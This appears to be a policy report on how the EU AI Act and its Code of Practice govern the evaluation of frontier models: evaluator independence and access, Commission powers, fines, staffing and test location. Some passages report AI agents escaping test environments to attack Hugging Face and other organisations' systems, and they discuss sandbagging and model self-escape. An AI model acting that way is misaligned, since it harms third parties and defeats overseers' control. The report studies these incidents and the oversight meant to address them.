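The random samples are especially useful because they prevent a developer from picking only the most reassuring transcripts, and can reveal when a model scored badly only because a software bug stopped it from using its tools. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

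The developer must provide the report by the time it releases the model. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The Code therefore gives the Office no set period to review a model before release. Developers may redact the report only where national security law requires it. This exception might keep the Office from seeing some results of classified American tests.

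The Code deals with models that keep changing better than a single pre-release test does. When a developer makes a deliberate change that undermines its case for the model's safety, it must repeat the full assessment and update the report before customers get the new version. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed. AISI, by contrast, needs the developer's consent for every retest.

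The public sees much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive details.

After release, the Code gives precise deadlines for the Act's duty to report incidents "without undue delay". They run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the initial report |
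|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its own escape | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer must also report if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, so it can't wait for a full investigation.

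Developers that follow the Code must plan their security against disloyal staff, the model itself, and outside attackers comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. This definition of outside attackers does not include hostile states, which have far larger budgets. A developer may still need to defend against such states, because its protection must suit the threats it expects.

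### Outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to their own staff. These evaluators can be people or organisations, but they must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must reach their conclusions free from its control. They also need expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and good information security. The developer chooses them and explains its choice in the Model Report.

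A developer does not need outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the old one's, apart from minor increases that don't add materially to the risk. This exception suits a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. A new flagship will rarely qualify, because developers release flagships to offer greater capabilities. The exception applies risk by risk, so a model that is much better at hacking but no better at biology might need outside tests only for hacking.

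The choice of reference model is a weak point because a model can qualify without having gone through the Code's full assessment or had an outside evaluator. It qualifies if it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, the developer knows it well, and there is no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

The developer can also proceed without outside evaluators if it searched for qualified ones and found none. It must start the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days (four weeks), and then account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. While the Code was being drafted, the European think tank interface recommended outside assessment by default, with an exemption only after a failed four-week search. The final text is similar, but it gives the four-week period only as an example and adds the exception for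 similarly safe models.

The requirement of financial independence is hard to apply because evaluators need to earn a living. Google DeepMind pays outside evaluators for their time, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. An evaluator probably depends financially on a developer that is its only client, but probably not on one that is among twenty paying clients. The Code's definition gives no numerical threshold for dependence.

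In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on what evaluators hired by developers should have to show. At the workshop on 15 July, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It published its report on 21 October, with the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The participants were broadly positive but raised concerns and suggested criteria for judging financial and management independence. The Office warned that its views might change as the field develops. The proposal does not cover the experts whom the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations.

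A shared scoring system could make it harder for a developer to pick a friendly or inexperienced evaluator. It could also settle disputes over a developer's claim that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator. But interface had wanted a formal accreditation scheme, which would let a developer know in advance whether the AI Office considers an evaluator suitable.

### How much access, and for how long

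Appendix 3.4 sets out what evaluators need, and Appendix 3.5 extends this to outside evaluators. Evaluators should get adequate access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and, where appropriate, to its internal workings and chain of thought (the text a model writes while reasoning towards an answer). They also need relevant information about its training and past test results, enough computing power, and help from engineers. Developers may not store or analyse outside evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission. AISI seeks much the same guarantee in its voluntary agreements.

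The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for "most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". This covers designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) at one point calls this a requirement, but the Code introduces the 20 days with "for example". The binding commitment is to allow enough time for the risk and the method. A developer that allows only ten days has not automatically broken the Code, but it would need a good explanation.

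Developers have often allowed much less. In the table below, the Anthropic figure comes from Charnock and colleagues. The other figures come from the Future of Life Institute, which relied partly on companies' answers to a survey. The Institute's figures are for the longest access any outside evaluator had, so others may have had less.

| Developer and model | Outside access before release | Compared with four weeks |
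|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | about 1 week | much shorter |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | more than 2 weeks, up to 3 | shorter |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | more than 3 weeks, up to 5 | could be either |
| xAI, Grok-4 | more than 5 weeks | longer |
| Meta, Llama 4 | no figure | unknown |

Charnock and colleagues write that no developer appears to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. xAI's answer contradicts this, but xAI did not name its evaluators, so nobody can confirm its answer with them. All these models date from 2025, before the Commission could impose fines, and developers may have given evaluators more time since.

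The clearest case of a shorter test period is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave AISI an early version on 22 September 2025, about seven weeks after signing the Code, and released the model a week later. Signing the Code therefore did not immediately lead to four-week tests. This doesn't prove a breach, because the Code gives 20 business days only as an example and Anthropic may have had grounds for an exception. Even four weeks may be too short for a full sequence of tests like AISI's.

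A longer evaluation can also delay a release. It takes up more of the developer's staff time and leaves more time for the released version to diverge from the checkpoint that the evaluators have.

The Code is even less definite about the depth of access. Charnock and colleagues try to make it concrete by proposing three levels:

- **Access Level 1:** evaluators can question the model and read its answers and chain of thought. They can use a version without refusal training and switch off the filters, but can't look inside the model. They receive basic information about training and safeguards. The paper considers this the minimum under the Code.
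- **Access Level 2:** evaluators can also fine-tune the model and see the probabilities it gives to possible next words. They learn in detail how the developer ran its own tests.
- **Access Level 3:** evaluators can inspect and change the model's internal workings, and they receive full internal test reports and detailed information about the training data.

Deeper access helps evaluators find abilities that ordinary questions may not bring out. Fine-tuning can reveal them, and inspecting the model's internal activity may show whether it is underperforming on purpose. But evaluators could also learn trade secrets or leak ways around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, and that Level 2 access is already feasible. They found no case of an outside evaluator getting Level 3 access to a model that its developer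 keeps private.

The researchers' minimum may be too low for some models. Under the Code, evaluators should get access to a model's internal activity where appropriate, but the paper includes full access of this kind only in Level 3. The levels are the researchers' interpretation of the Code, and the AI Office could demand more.

After release, signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. This would be a change for some developers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators who test a model before release need its approval to publish findings from that period.

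### Signing the Code, or complying without it

Signing is voluntary, and 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral (Kroet, 2025). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has accepted the rules on evaluation but must show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. No Chinese company was on the initial list, according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign and was still not on the European Commission's published list in September 2026.

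Signing the Code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with Article 55. The developer knows which documents to prepare, and the AI Office can check them against the Code's commitments. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Office may still not be satisfied. The Office also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That leniency ended in August 2026. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

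Meta's Joel Kaplan said the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. But Meta still has all four duties under Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that it offers in the EU. Until there is a European standard it can follow instead, it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. It might submit its own risk framework, test results and security measures. The Commission then assesses them, and will probably end up comparing them with what signatories do. It can also request documents and evaluate the model itself under Articles 91 to 93, whether or not the developer has signed the Code.

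Kaplan's complaint is partly justified on the question of outside evaluators. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models and assess the risks, but it does not mention independent evaluators. The European Commission still describes their involvement as a key element of the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If Meta relied entirely on its own testers, it could argue that the article requires nothing more. The Commission could reply that a company's tests of its own product are not adequate evidence about the most dangerous risks, and only the Court of Justice could settle the dispute.

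## How the European Commission can evaluate a model itself

If a developer's own evidence doesn't satisfy the European Commission, the Commission can test the model itself. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act let it demand information, demand access to a model for an evaluation, and request changes. Article 101 lets it fine developers that refuse. By early December the Commission had sent several rounds of information requests, but there are no reports of a formal demand for access to a model.

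AI Office staff have discussed risk assessment with developers since August 2025, a year before the formal powers began. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes these talks as a "first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases that talks can't resolve.

### Requests for information

The Commission can ask a developer for the documents the Act requires it to keep, such as records of its model evaluations, and for any other information needed to judge whether the developer complies. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer's lawyers may reply, but the developer remains responsible for what they send.

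The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the AI Office, can ask the Commission to send a request. The panel has 60 members, according to GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act*.

The Commission can only learn what the developer knows by requesting information. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that AI companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. If a developer has never tested a model for some ability, the Commission needs access to the model to find out whether it has that ability.

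### Grounds for an evaluation

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model for two reasons. It can check whether the developer complies with the Act if an information request has not provided enough information to tell. It can also investigate systemic risks, particularly after the scientific panel has sent it a formal warning called a qualified alert. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

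The Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check compliance, but only after requesting information. To investigate systemic risk, it can evaluate only models legally classified as posing that risk, but it doesn't have to request information first. If the panel warned that a new model could disable power stations, for example, the Office could start testing immediately. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers as a sequence of escalating steps. The Commission will probably follow that sequence, but it doesn't always have to.

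Before asking for access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests, safeguards and other precautions. The dialogue could make a test unnecessary, or show the Office which tests the developer has neglected. It also warns the developer that a test may be coming, and the Office can skip it if it fears that the developer would use the time to change the model.

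Article 92 doesn't tie an evaluation to a model's release, so a developer under investigation by the AI Office can still release its model unless the Commission takes a separate step to stop it.

### Access up to the level of an employee

Article 92 mentions only source code, APIs (the connections through which other programs use a model) and "further appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, is much more specific. The Commission can ask for access to:

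- the model through an API, as a customer would use it;
- the source code;
- the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the state of the system while it runs, which evaluators may inspect and modify;
- the model from inside the company, up to every level of access that employees have.

The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. An API is probably enough to check whether a filter blocks questions about nerve agents. If the Office suspects that a model is hiding an ability, it may need to examine the model's internal activity or train it further. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access, and much of the list matches the deepest one. They had never seen an outside evaluator get that level of access to a model that its developer keeps private.

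The Commission must specify in its decision what the developer has to provide, by what means and by when. It can also set minimum speeds for single answers and for the volume of work that the connection can handle. Speed matters because a developer could ruin a long test by giving complete but very slow access. AISI, for example, allowed each attempt on its simulated network up to 100 million tokens. The regulation also forbids technical or other constraints that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

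The Commission can make the developer switch off logging of its tests, as far as necessary to keep them confidential and reliable. But those logs could also help to catch a thief who had got into the Commission's account. When journalists asked in May how the EU would protect any model it received, Commission spokesman Regnier promised precautions but gave no specifics, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

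Evaluators with employee-level access still have to make difficult judgements. Martino Lena argues that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody obliges them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices. The AI Office will have to make the same choices in its own tests. Hungary has proposed more access, with EU safety teams inside the companies, but even a team with all the model's weights could stop testing too early.

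### Experts who test for the Commission

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It may choose them through a public call, directly from the scientific panel, or under the EU's procurement rules. It can also keep a list of people who answered a call and appoint from it without a new selection, which could save weeks when a developer is about to replace the model.

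The Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources when judging whether an expert is independent, as well as contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether the expert has tested for the Commission before. None of these factors automatically excludes an expert. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain proper security.

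A developer can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission may end the appointment only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. This standard makes it harder for a developer to delay a test by challenging one expert after another. The Commission may also dismiss an expert whose circumstances have changed enough to cast serious doubt on their independence, or who fails to protect confidential information.

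### Corrective measures

The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recover copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

Under Article 93, the European Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. Tests by AISI, a private evaluator or ENISA might persuade the AI Office to open its own evaluation, but they don't appear to be enough by themselves. The article sets no such condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, only the general one that any measure must be necessary and appropriate. It would be odd if the Commission could remove a model from the market on weaker evidence than it needs to request a better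 filter, so a court may have to explain how the provisions fit together.

During a structured dialogue, the developer can also offer to fix the problem, and the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often settle a case by making promises instead of waiting for a finding against them.

The Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The Commission may therefore be unable to use interim measures against a dangerous model whose developer appears to have complied with the Act.

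On 11 September Regnier reminded developers that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall their models in extreme cases. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had never before publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

### Fines

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose models, ignores an information request, refuses a corrective measure or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine in each case is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

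Article 101 sets no lower maximum fine for withholding information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. He may have taken the figures from the rules on AI systems, which set them for misleading information, according to a Mondaq article on the Commission's first requests. If the fine for refusing access were much smaller, a developer with something to hide would gain from refusing. Christoph estimates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

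Even a fine doesn't give the Commission access to the model. Before imposing one, the Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The developer can see the documents behind the findings, and outside lawyers and technical experts it names can normally see the full file. If fined, the developer can go to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer that releases a new flagship model every few months could easily replace the model in question before the case ends.

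The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. A request for information or access restarts this period, but the total normally can't exceed ten years.

### Which criticisms the final text met

The Commission published a draft of the implementing regulation on 12 March 2026. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), submitted for the Future of Life Institute, supported the broad access, the power to disable logging and the interim measures. Uuk cited METR's test of OpenAI's o3 model as a reason for deeper access. METR had warned that its setup could not reliably catch "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly.

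Uuk also made seven groups of recommendations, and the final regulation meets few of them in full:

| What the Institute wanted | What the final regulation contains | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Experts have no current ties to any developer, and stricter rules on past ties apply from August 2028 | Experts must stay independent while appointed; the Commission weighs their ties case by case | Partly |
| Experts publicly declare three years of interests | Experts must declare interests; no express duty to publish the declarations | Partly |
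| Experts can't join a developer for 12 months afterwards | No such rule | No |
| The Commission must dismiss experts who lose their independence | It may dismiss them | Partly |
| Interim measures expressly cover models already on the market, and remain available during proceedings | No express mention of such models; only before proceedings open | No |
| The identity of businesses that complain is confidential | Only general protection for confidential information | No |
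| Clear rules on periodic penalties for continuing breaches | Mentions these penalties without grounds or amounts | No |
| The Commission publishes summaries of its findings, and outsiders can submit evidence | No such rules | No |
| The length of an evaluation suits the model's complexity and risk | No rule on length | No |
| Access to the model both with and without its safeguards | No express mention, but a ban on constraints that impede the evaluation | Arguably |

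The duty to declare interests is the clearest improvement, since Uuk had criticised the draft for lacking one. The duty also refers to the scientific panel's rules, which according to Uuk cover the interests of close relatives.

The Institute pointed out that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, but it wanted the AI Office to accept people straight from AI developers until August 2028, because so few others have the skills. The final regulation makes this possible, since it doesn't automatically exclude anyone for past ties. Without a waiting period after an evaluation, though, an expert could test a company's model in March and start working there in April, so experts who hope for such a job have a reason to be lenient.

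The lack of rules on periodic penalties could also matter, because a penalty that grows every day keeps pressure on a developer to grant access, while a single fine has less effect once the developer has decided to pay it.

The regulation's lack of a publication rule may matter most to people outside the Commission. The Commission could evaluate a model, find a serious problem and settle it with the developer without having to publish even a summary.

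### Information requests since August

The Commission first used its new powers in late August. Mätzler, who represents developers in dealings with the AI Office and so was well placed to know, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that is probably the date of the announcement, since it was a Saturday and Virkkunen announced the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

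In its requests about safety, the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. Its copyright requests went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies in all, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, though Mondaq gives that number for the copyright requests alone. The Commission did not name the recipients.

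Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems, companies don't have to answer a simple request. Article 91, which covers models, has no such category, and Article 101 allows fines for ignoring any Article 91 request. A developer that ignored a letter because of its title would run a serious risk of being fined.

The Commission then turned to a series of escapes from tests. In July, AI agents running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission asked both companies about these incidents in October and sent more questions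 on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and whether any had affected Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so experts cited by Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* thought it did not apply. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's reply that the Act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. The Commission can also point to Article 55, which requires developers to deal with systemic risks that arise from developing a model. But the same official said that the Commission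 would not apply the rules during testing itself. If it keeps to that, it will have trouble using Article 92 to demand access to a model before its release, when AISI and CAISI do some of their most useful work.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. This statement is the best available evidence that the Commission had not demanded access to either company's models under Article 92. It is not quite conclusive, because the spokesperson was answering a question about the escapes, and the Commission could have made a separate demand without announcing it.

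### ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

On 10 September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. ENISA had waited about a week for Astra and five months for a Mythos model.

Anthropic faced political pressure during the longer wait, according to The Next Web. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice.

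The Commission's new powers may not explain its quick access to Astra, which came out a month after they took effect. OpenAI had already offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May, when nobody could compel it to. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic by then without reaching that stage. OpenAI's greater willingness to cooperate and the American export restrictions on Mythos probably explain much of the difference between the companies.

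Article 92 gives the Commission the power to demand access to a model for an evaluation, and the Commission may appoint independent experts. The Next Web credits Article 55 with giving regulators the ability to examine models, but that article contains developers' duties. No source shows that ENISA's access rested on Article 92, and there is no report that the Commission appointed ENISA or issued an access decision.

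If the access was voluntary, ENISA has to rely on what the companies agreed to. The implementing regulation's rules on weights, speed and logging apply when the Commission makes a formal demand. Anthropic could stop cooperating without facing a fine for refusing access under Article 92. If ENISA found that Mythos 5 could cripple a hospital network, the Commission would probably need its own evaluation before it could request risk reduction under Article 93. The finding would be a good reason to start one, and might persuade Anthropic to act before then.

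### Does the AI Office have enough people?

The AI Office is larger than its reported 36-person enforcement team. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports, citing a Commission official, that the Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 people in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, put the number working on enforcement at about 35. The figure of 36 therefore probably describes one team or one kind of work, and may not include the safety specialists.

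Even with both teams, 72 people is a small staff for this work. They must read risk frameworks and Model Reports, follow up incidents, and assess replies from more than 30 companies. A 2026 amendment to the Act also made the Office responsible for supervising AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, and AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. AISI reports from its own work that a thorough evaluation of one frontier model can occupy specialists for over a month.

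The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Office can fill part of the gap with outside help from contractors, the scientific panel and its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor whose role includes model evaluation. But its own staff have to choose what to test, judge the results and defend them against a developer that knows its model far better than they do.

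Touzet wants the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and to start early, because she expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's duties taking effect. It fined nobody in the first year, but he argues that platforms still began to take the law more seriously. The Commission had more staff for that work, and years of experience in competition cases.

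Information requests require the least effort of the Commission's powers, because the developer does most of the work. An evaluation under Article 92 takes scarce specialists away from other tasks, so the Office has a practical reason to rely on requests and voluntary access as long as developers cooperate.

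## Whether evaluations must take place in the Union

EU law does not require anyone to evaluate a general-purpose model on EU territory. A developer in San Francisco can test its model there, on American servers and with American outside evaluators, and still meet its duties under Article 55. It is easy to assume otherwise, because the AI Act and the rules made under it mention the Union so often. But "in the Union" can mean at least five things, and only some of them are requirements:

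| What "in the Union" could mean | Does EU law require it? |
|---|---|
| The law applies because the developer offers the model in the Union | Yes, the Act's duties depend on this |
| The developer assesses risks "at Union level" | Yes, if the model has systemic risk |
| The evaluator is based in the Union | No, though the Commission could ask for this when it chooses its own experts |
| The model or the computers running it are in the Union | No, though the Commission might be able to demand it in a particular case |
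| An EU authority does the testing | No, but the AI Office may test |

### The market and the risks

The Act covers any developer that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the developer is based, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*. If Anthropic offered a model only in the United States, Article 55 would normally not apply, even if Anthropic had run every test in Paris.

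Before offering a model in the Union, a foreign developer must appoint an authorised representative based there and set out the representative's tasks in a written mandate, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The AI Office can ask to see the mandate. If the Commission requests access to a model under Article 92, the developer or its representative must respond. The representative gives the Commission a contact in the Union, but it doesn't have to run any tests and could be a small office in Dublin with no copy of the model.

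The phrase "at Union level" in Articles 55 and 92 concerns the harm a model could do. A model's ability to break into a hospital's network doesn't depend on where its testers work. Testing for some risks does require knowledge of Europe. For example, a developer that wants to know whether its model could mislead Hungarian voters needs tests in Hungarian and people who understand Hungarian politics. It can hire those people without moving the evaluation to Hungary, and a good Hungarian test run in California would be a better guide to this risk than an English-only test run in Brussels.

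### The evaluators and the hardware

The Code of Practice's definition of an independent external evaluator requires independence from the developer but doesn't restrict where the evaluator is based, so METR's location in Berkeley doesn't disqualify it.

The European Commission's implementing regulation likewise doesn't require experts who test on the Commission's behalf to live or have an office in the Union. But the Commission sets the selection criteria when it invites experts to apply, so it could still ask for people based in the Union. If it appoints from the scientific panel instead, the panel's membership rules could limit who is eligible.

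The regulation does not specify where the model or its hardware must be during an evaluation. It mentions the Commission's premises as a place where a developer's outside lawyers and experts may read the case file, but that provision does not concern model testing. Its rules on communication are mostly designed for people working remotely. Developers normally send documents digitally, and the Commission decides how and for how long they share live information through an API. The Commission may first invite the developer to suggest another method.

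An EU authority does not have to be involved in the testing either. Under Article 92 the AI Office "may" evaluate a model, so a model could be on sale in Europe for years without any EU official testing it. With the AI Office's present staff, that will probably happen to most models. Even when an EU body does test a model, the model can stay abroad. ENISA's staff in Athens could send prompts to a model on a server in Virginia and receive the answers within seconds.

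### Could the Commission insist on a place?

When the Commission demands access to a model, its decision must specify the "conditions" under which the developer provides access. The word is broad enough to include a place. For example, the Commission could try to make a developer put a copy of the model on a secure computer in Luxembourg. It could also ask to send its experts to the developer's data centre, since its right of access also covers the infrastructure that hosts the model.

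The European Commission would have to justify requiring an evaluation to take place in the Union. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission must give reasons for its requests under Article 92. If a remote connection lets the evaluators do everything they need, keeping a second copy of the model in the Union would mainly create another place from which it could be stolen. A developer could reasonably call that disproportionate. The Commission would have a better case if the developer had secretly recorded earlier tests, or if the evaluators needed classified information that could not leave a secure building. It can probably specify a location when a particular evaluation needs one, but it would struggle to defend a general rule that all evaluations take place in the Union. No access decision has been reported yet, so no court has ruled on the point.

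The Commission can also set a maximum delay for the model's answers. This would probably not push a developer towards servers in Europe, because a signal takes only about a tenth of a second to cross the Atlantic and back, which is trivial when a model takes several seconds or minutes to answer.

American law could be a bigger obstacle than distance. Sending a model's weights to Luxembourg would be an export, and the US government might forbid it. Anthropic would then have to choose between a European fine and breaking American law. The regulation lets a developer ask for more time if it gives good reasons before the deadline, which might help while the two governments negotiate. The regulation has no rule for what happens if they fail to agree.

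### Certifiers of high-risk systems must be European

The Act requires some assessors to be based in the Union, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as certain medical products. Before such a system goes on sale, an outside certifier called a notified body may have to check that it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 31* says a notified body must be established under the national law of a member state and have its own legal personality. Under Article 39, certifiers in countries that have an agreement with the EU may also be authorised to do this work.

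A certifier is easier to supervise and sue if it is legally established in the Union. It must carry liability insurance unless a member state accepts the liability or carries out the assessment itself. It must be independent of the system's developer and the developer's competitors, and it can't do consulting work that might compromise its judgement. These rules are much more detailed than the Code's definition of an independent external evaluator.

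A frontier model doesn't need a certificate from a notified body to go on sale. If a company builds a diagnostic tool for hospitals on GPT-6 Astra, the tool may need one, and the notified body would normally be European. OpenAI could still evaluate Astra's ability to assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons in California. Even for the hospital tool, Article 31 specifies where the notified body must be legally established, but not where it must carry out its tests.

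### The case for European testing capacity

Several governments nevertheless want Europe to be able to test frontier models itself. Finland and Estonia called for "independent capacity" to evaluate the most advanced models and their risks in a letter before a meeting of EU leaders on AI, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. They also wanted a plan for serious AI incidents and investment in European frontier models. In September, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission had called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. Governments that support mandatory testing also have to consider who will do it.

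The main argument for evaluation capacity in Europe is the EU's dependence on other countries. European hospitals, banks and power companies have to defend themselves against models that American companies build and American or British institutes test first. If those institutes fall behind, change priorities or stop publishing, as CAISI has, the EU needs another way to find out what a model can do. A Council of the EU document from July 2026 calls advanced AI cyber capabilities critical to the Union's security and notes that the frontier ones come mainly from outside the EU. Its evidence for how fast they are improving comes from AISI, in Britain. This could also suggest that the EU can use British results, but only as long as AISI keeps publishing them.

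The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) covers the wider argument about dependence. It summarises the views of more than 100 experts, who first met in April. They warned that models behind the frontier are an imperfect substitute for the best ones, and that the next one or two years could be decisive for Europe. They wanted the EU to become better able to access, choose, control and benefit from frontier models, and to work with trusted partners that face similar constraints. The Commission says the findings are not its official position.

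The published findings support European testing only indirectly. They don't list a testing laboratory among the priorities, and the experts considered computing infrastructure and the energy to run it the most urgent needs. Still, choosing well between two foreign models is hard without being able to test them. A ministry that wants to use one to protect its networks would want someone other than the seller to measure how often it misses an attack.

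The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argues that Europe cannot shape global AI governance without the technical capacity to develop and evaluate frontier systems independently. The argument is most convincing for agreements that require verification. If countries agreed not to release models above some level of hacking ability, an EU that could not measure that ability would have to rely on another government's assessment.

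The EU already has some technical staff. Fortune (2026) describes the AI Office's enforcement team as part of the EU's "tech sovereignty" strategy. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that most of the Office's AI safety staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The EU could enlarge this group, fund separate institutes or rely more on partners.

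### What a European laboratory would not solve

A laboratory in the Union could test only the models it had access to. AISI has more experience with frontier models than any EU body, yet Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before release, as Martino Lena points out. An equally skilled institute in Brussels would have the same problem with an uncooperative developer unless the Commission used its power to demand access. The Commission doesn't need a laboratory in Europe to use that power, because testing can be done remotely.

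A new institute would also need money and, above all, specialists. It would compete for them with the AI Office, AISI and the developers, which can usually pay more. If it hired ten of the AI Office's best testers, Europe would gain little testing capacity overall. Some EU politicians also have other priorities. At a meeting of digital ministers on 1 December, several officials put more weight on cybersecurity, investment and cooperation between member states, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*.

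Martino Lena's objection that developers set the standards for safety would apply to European testers too. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted the model's refusals as successes, assuming it could have done the tasks it refused. This avoids underestimating a dangerous model but may credit it with abilities it lacks. A European team would also have to decide how to score refusals, and if it copied OpenAI's scoring rules, it would repeat the judgement it was supposed to check.

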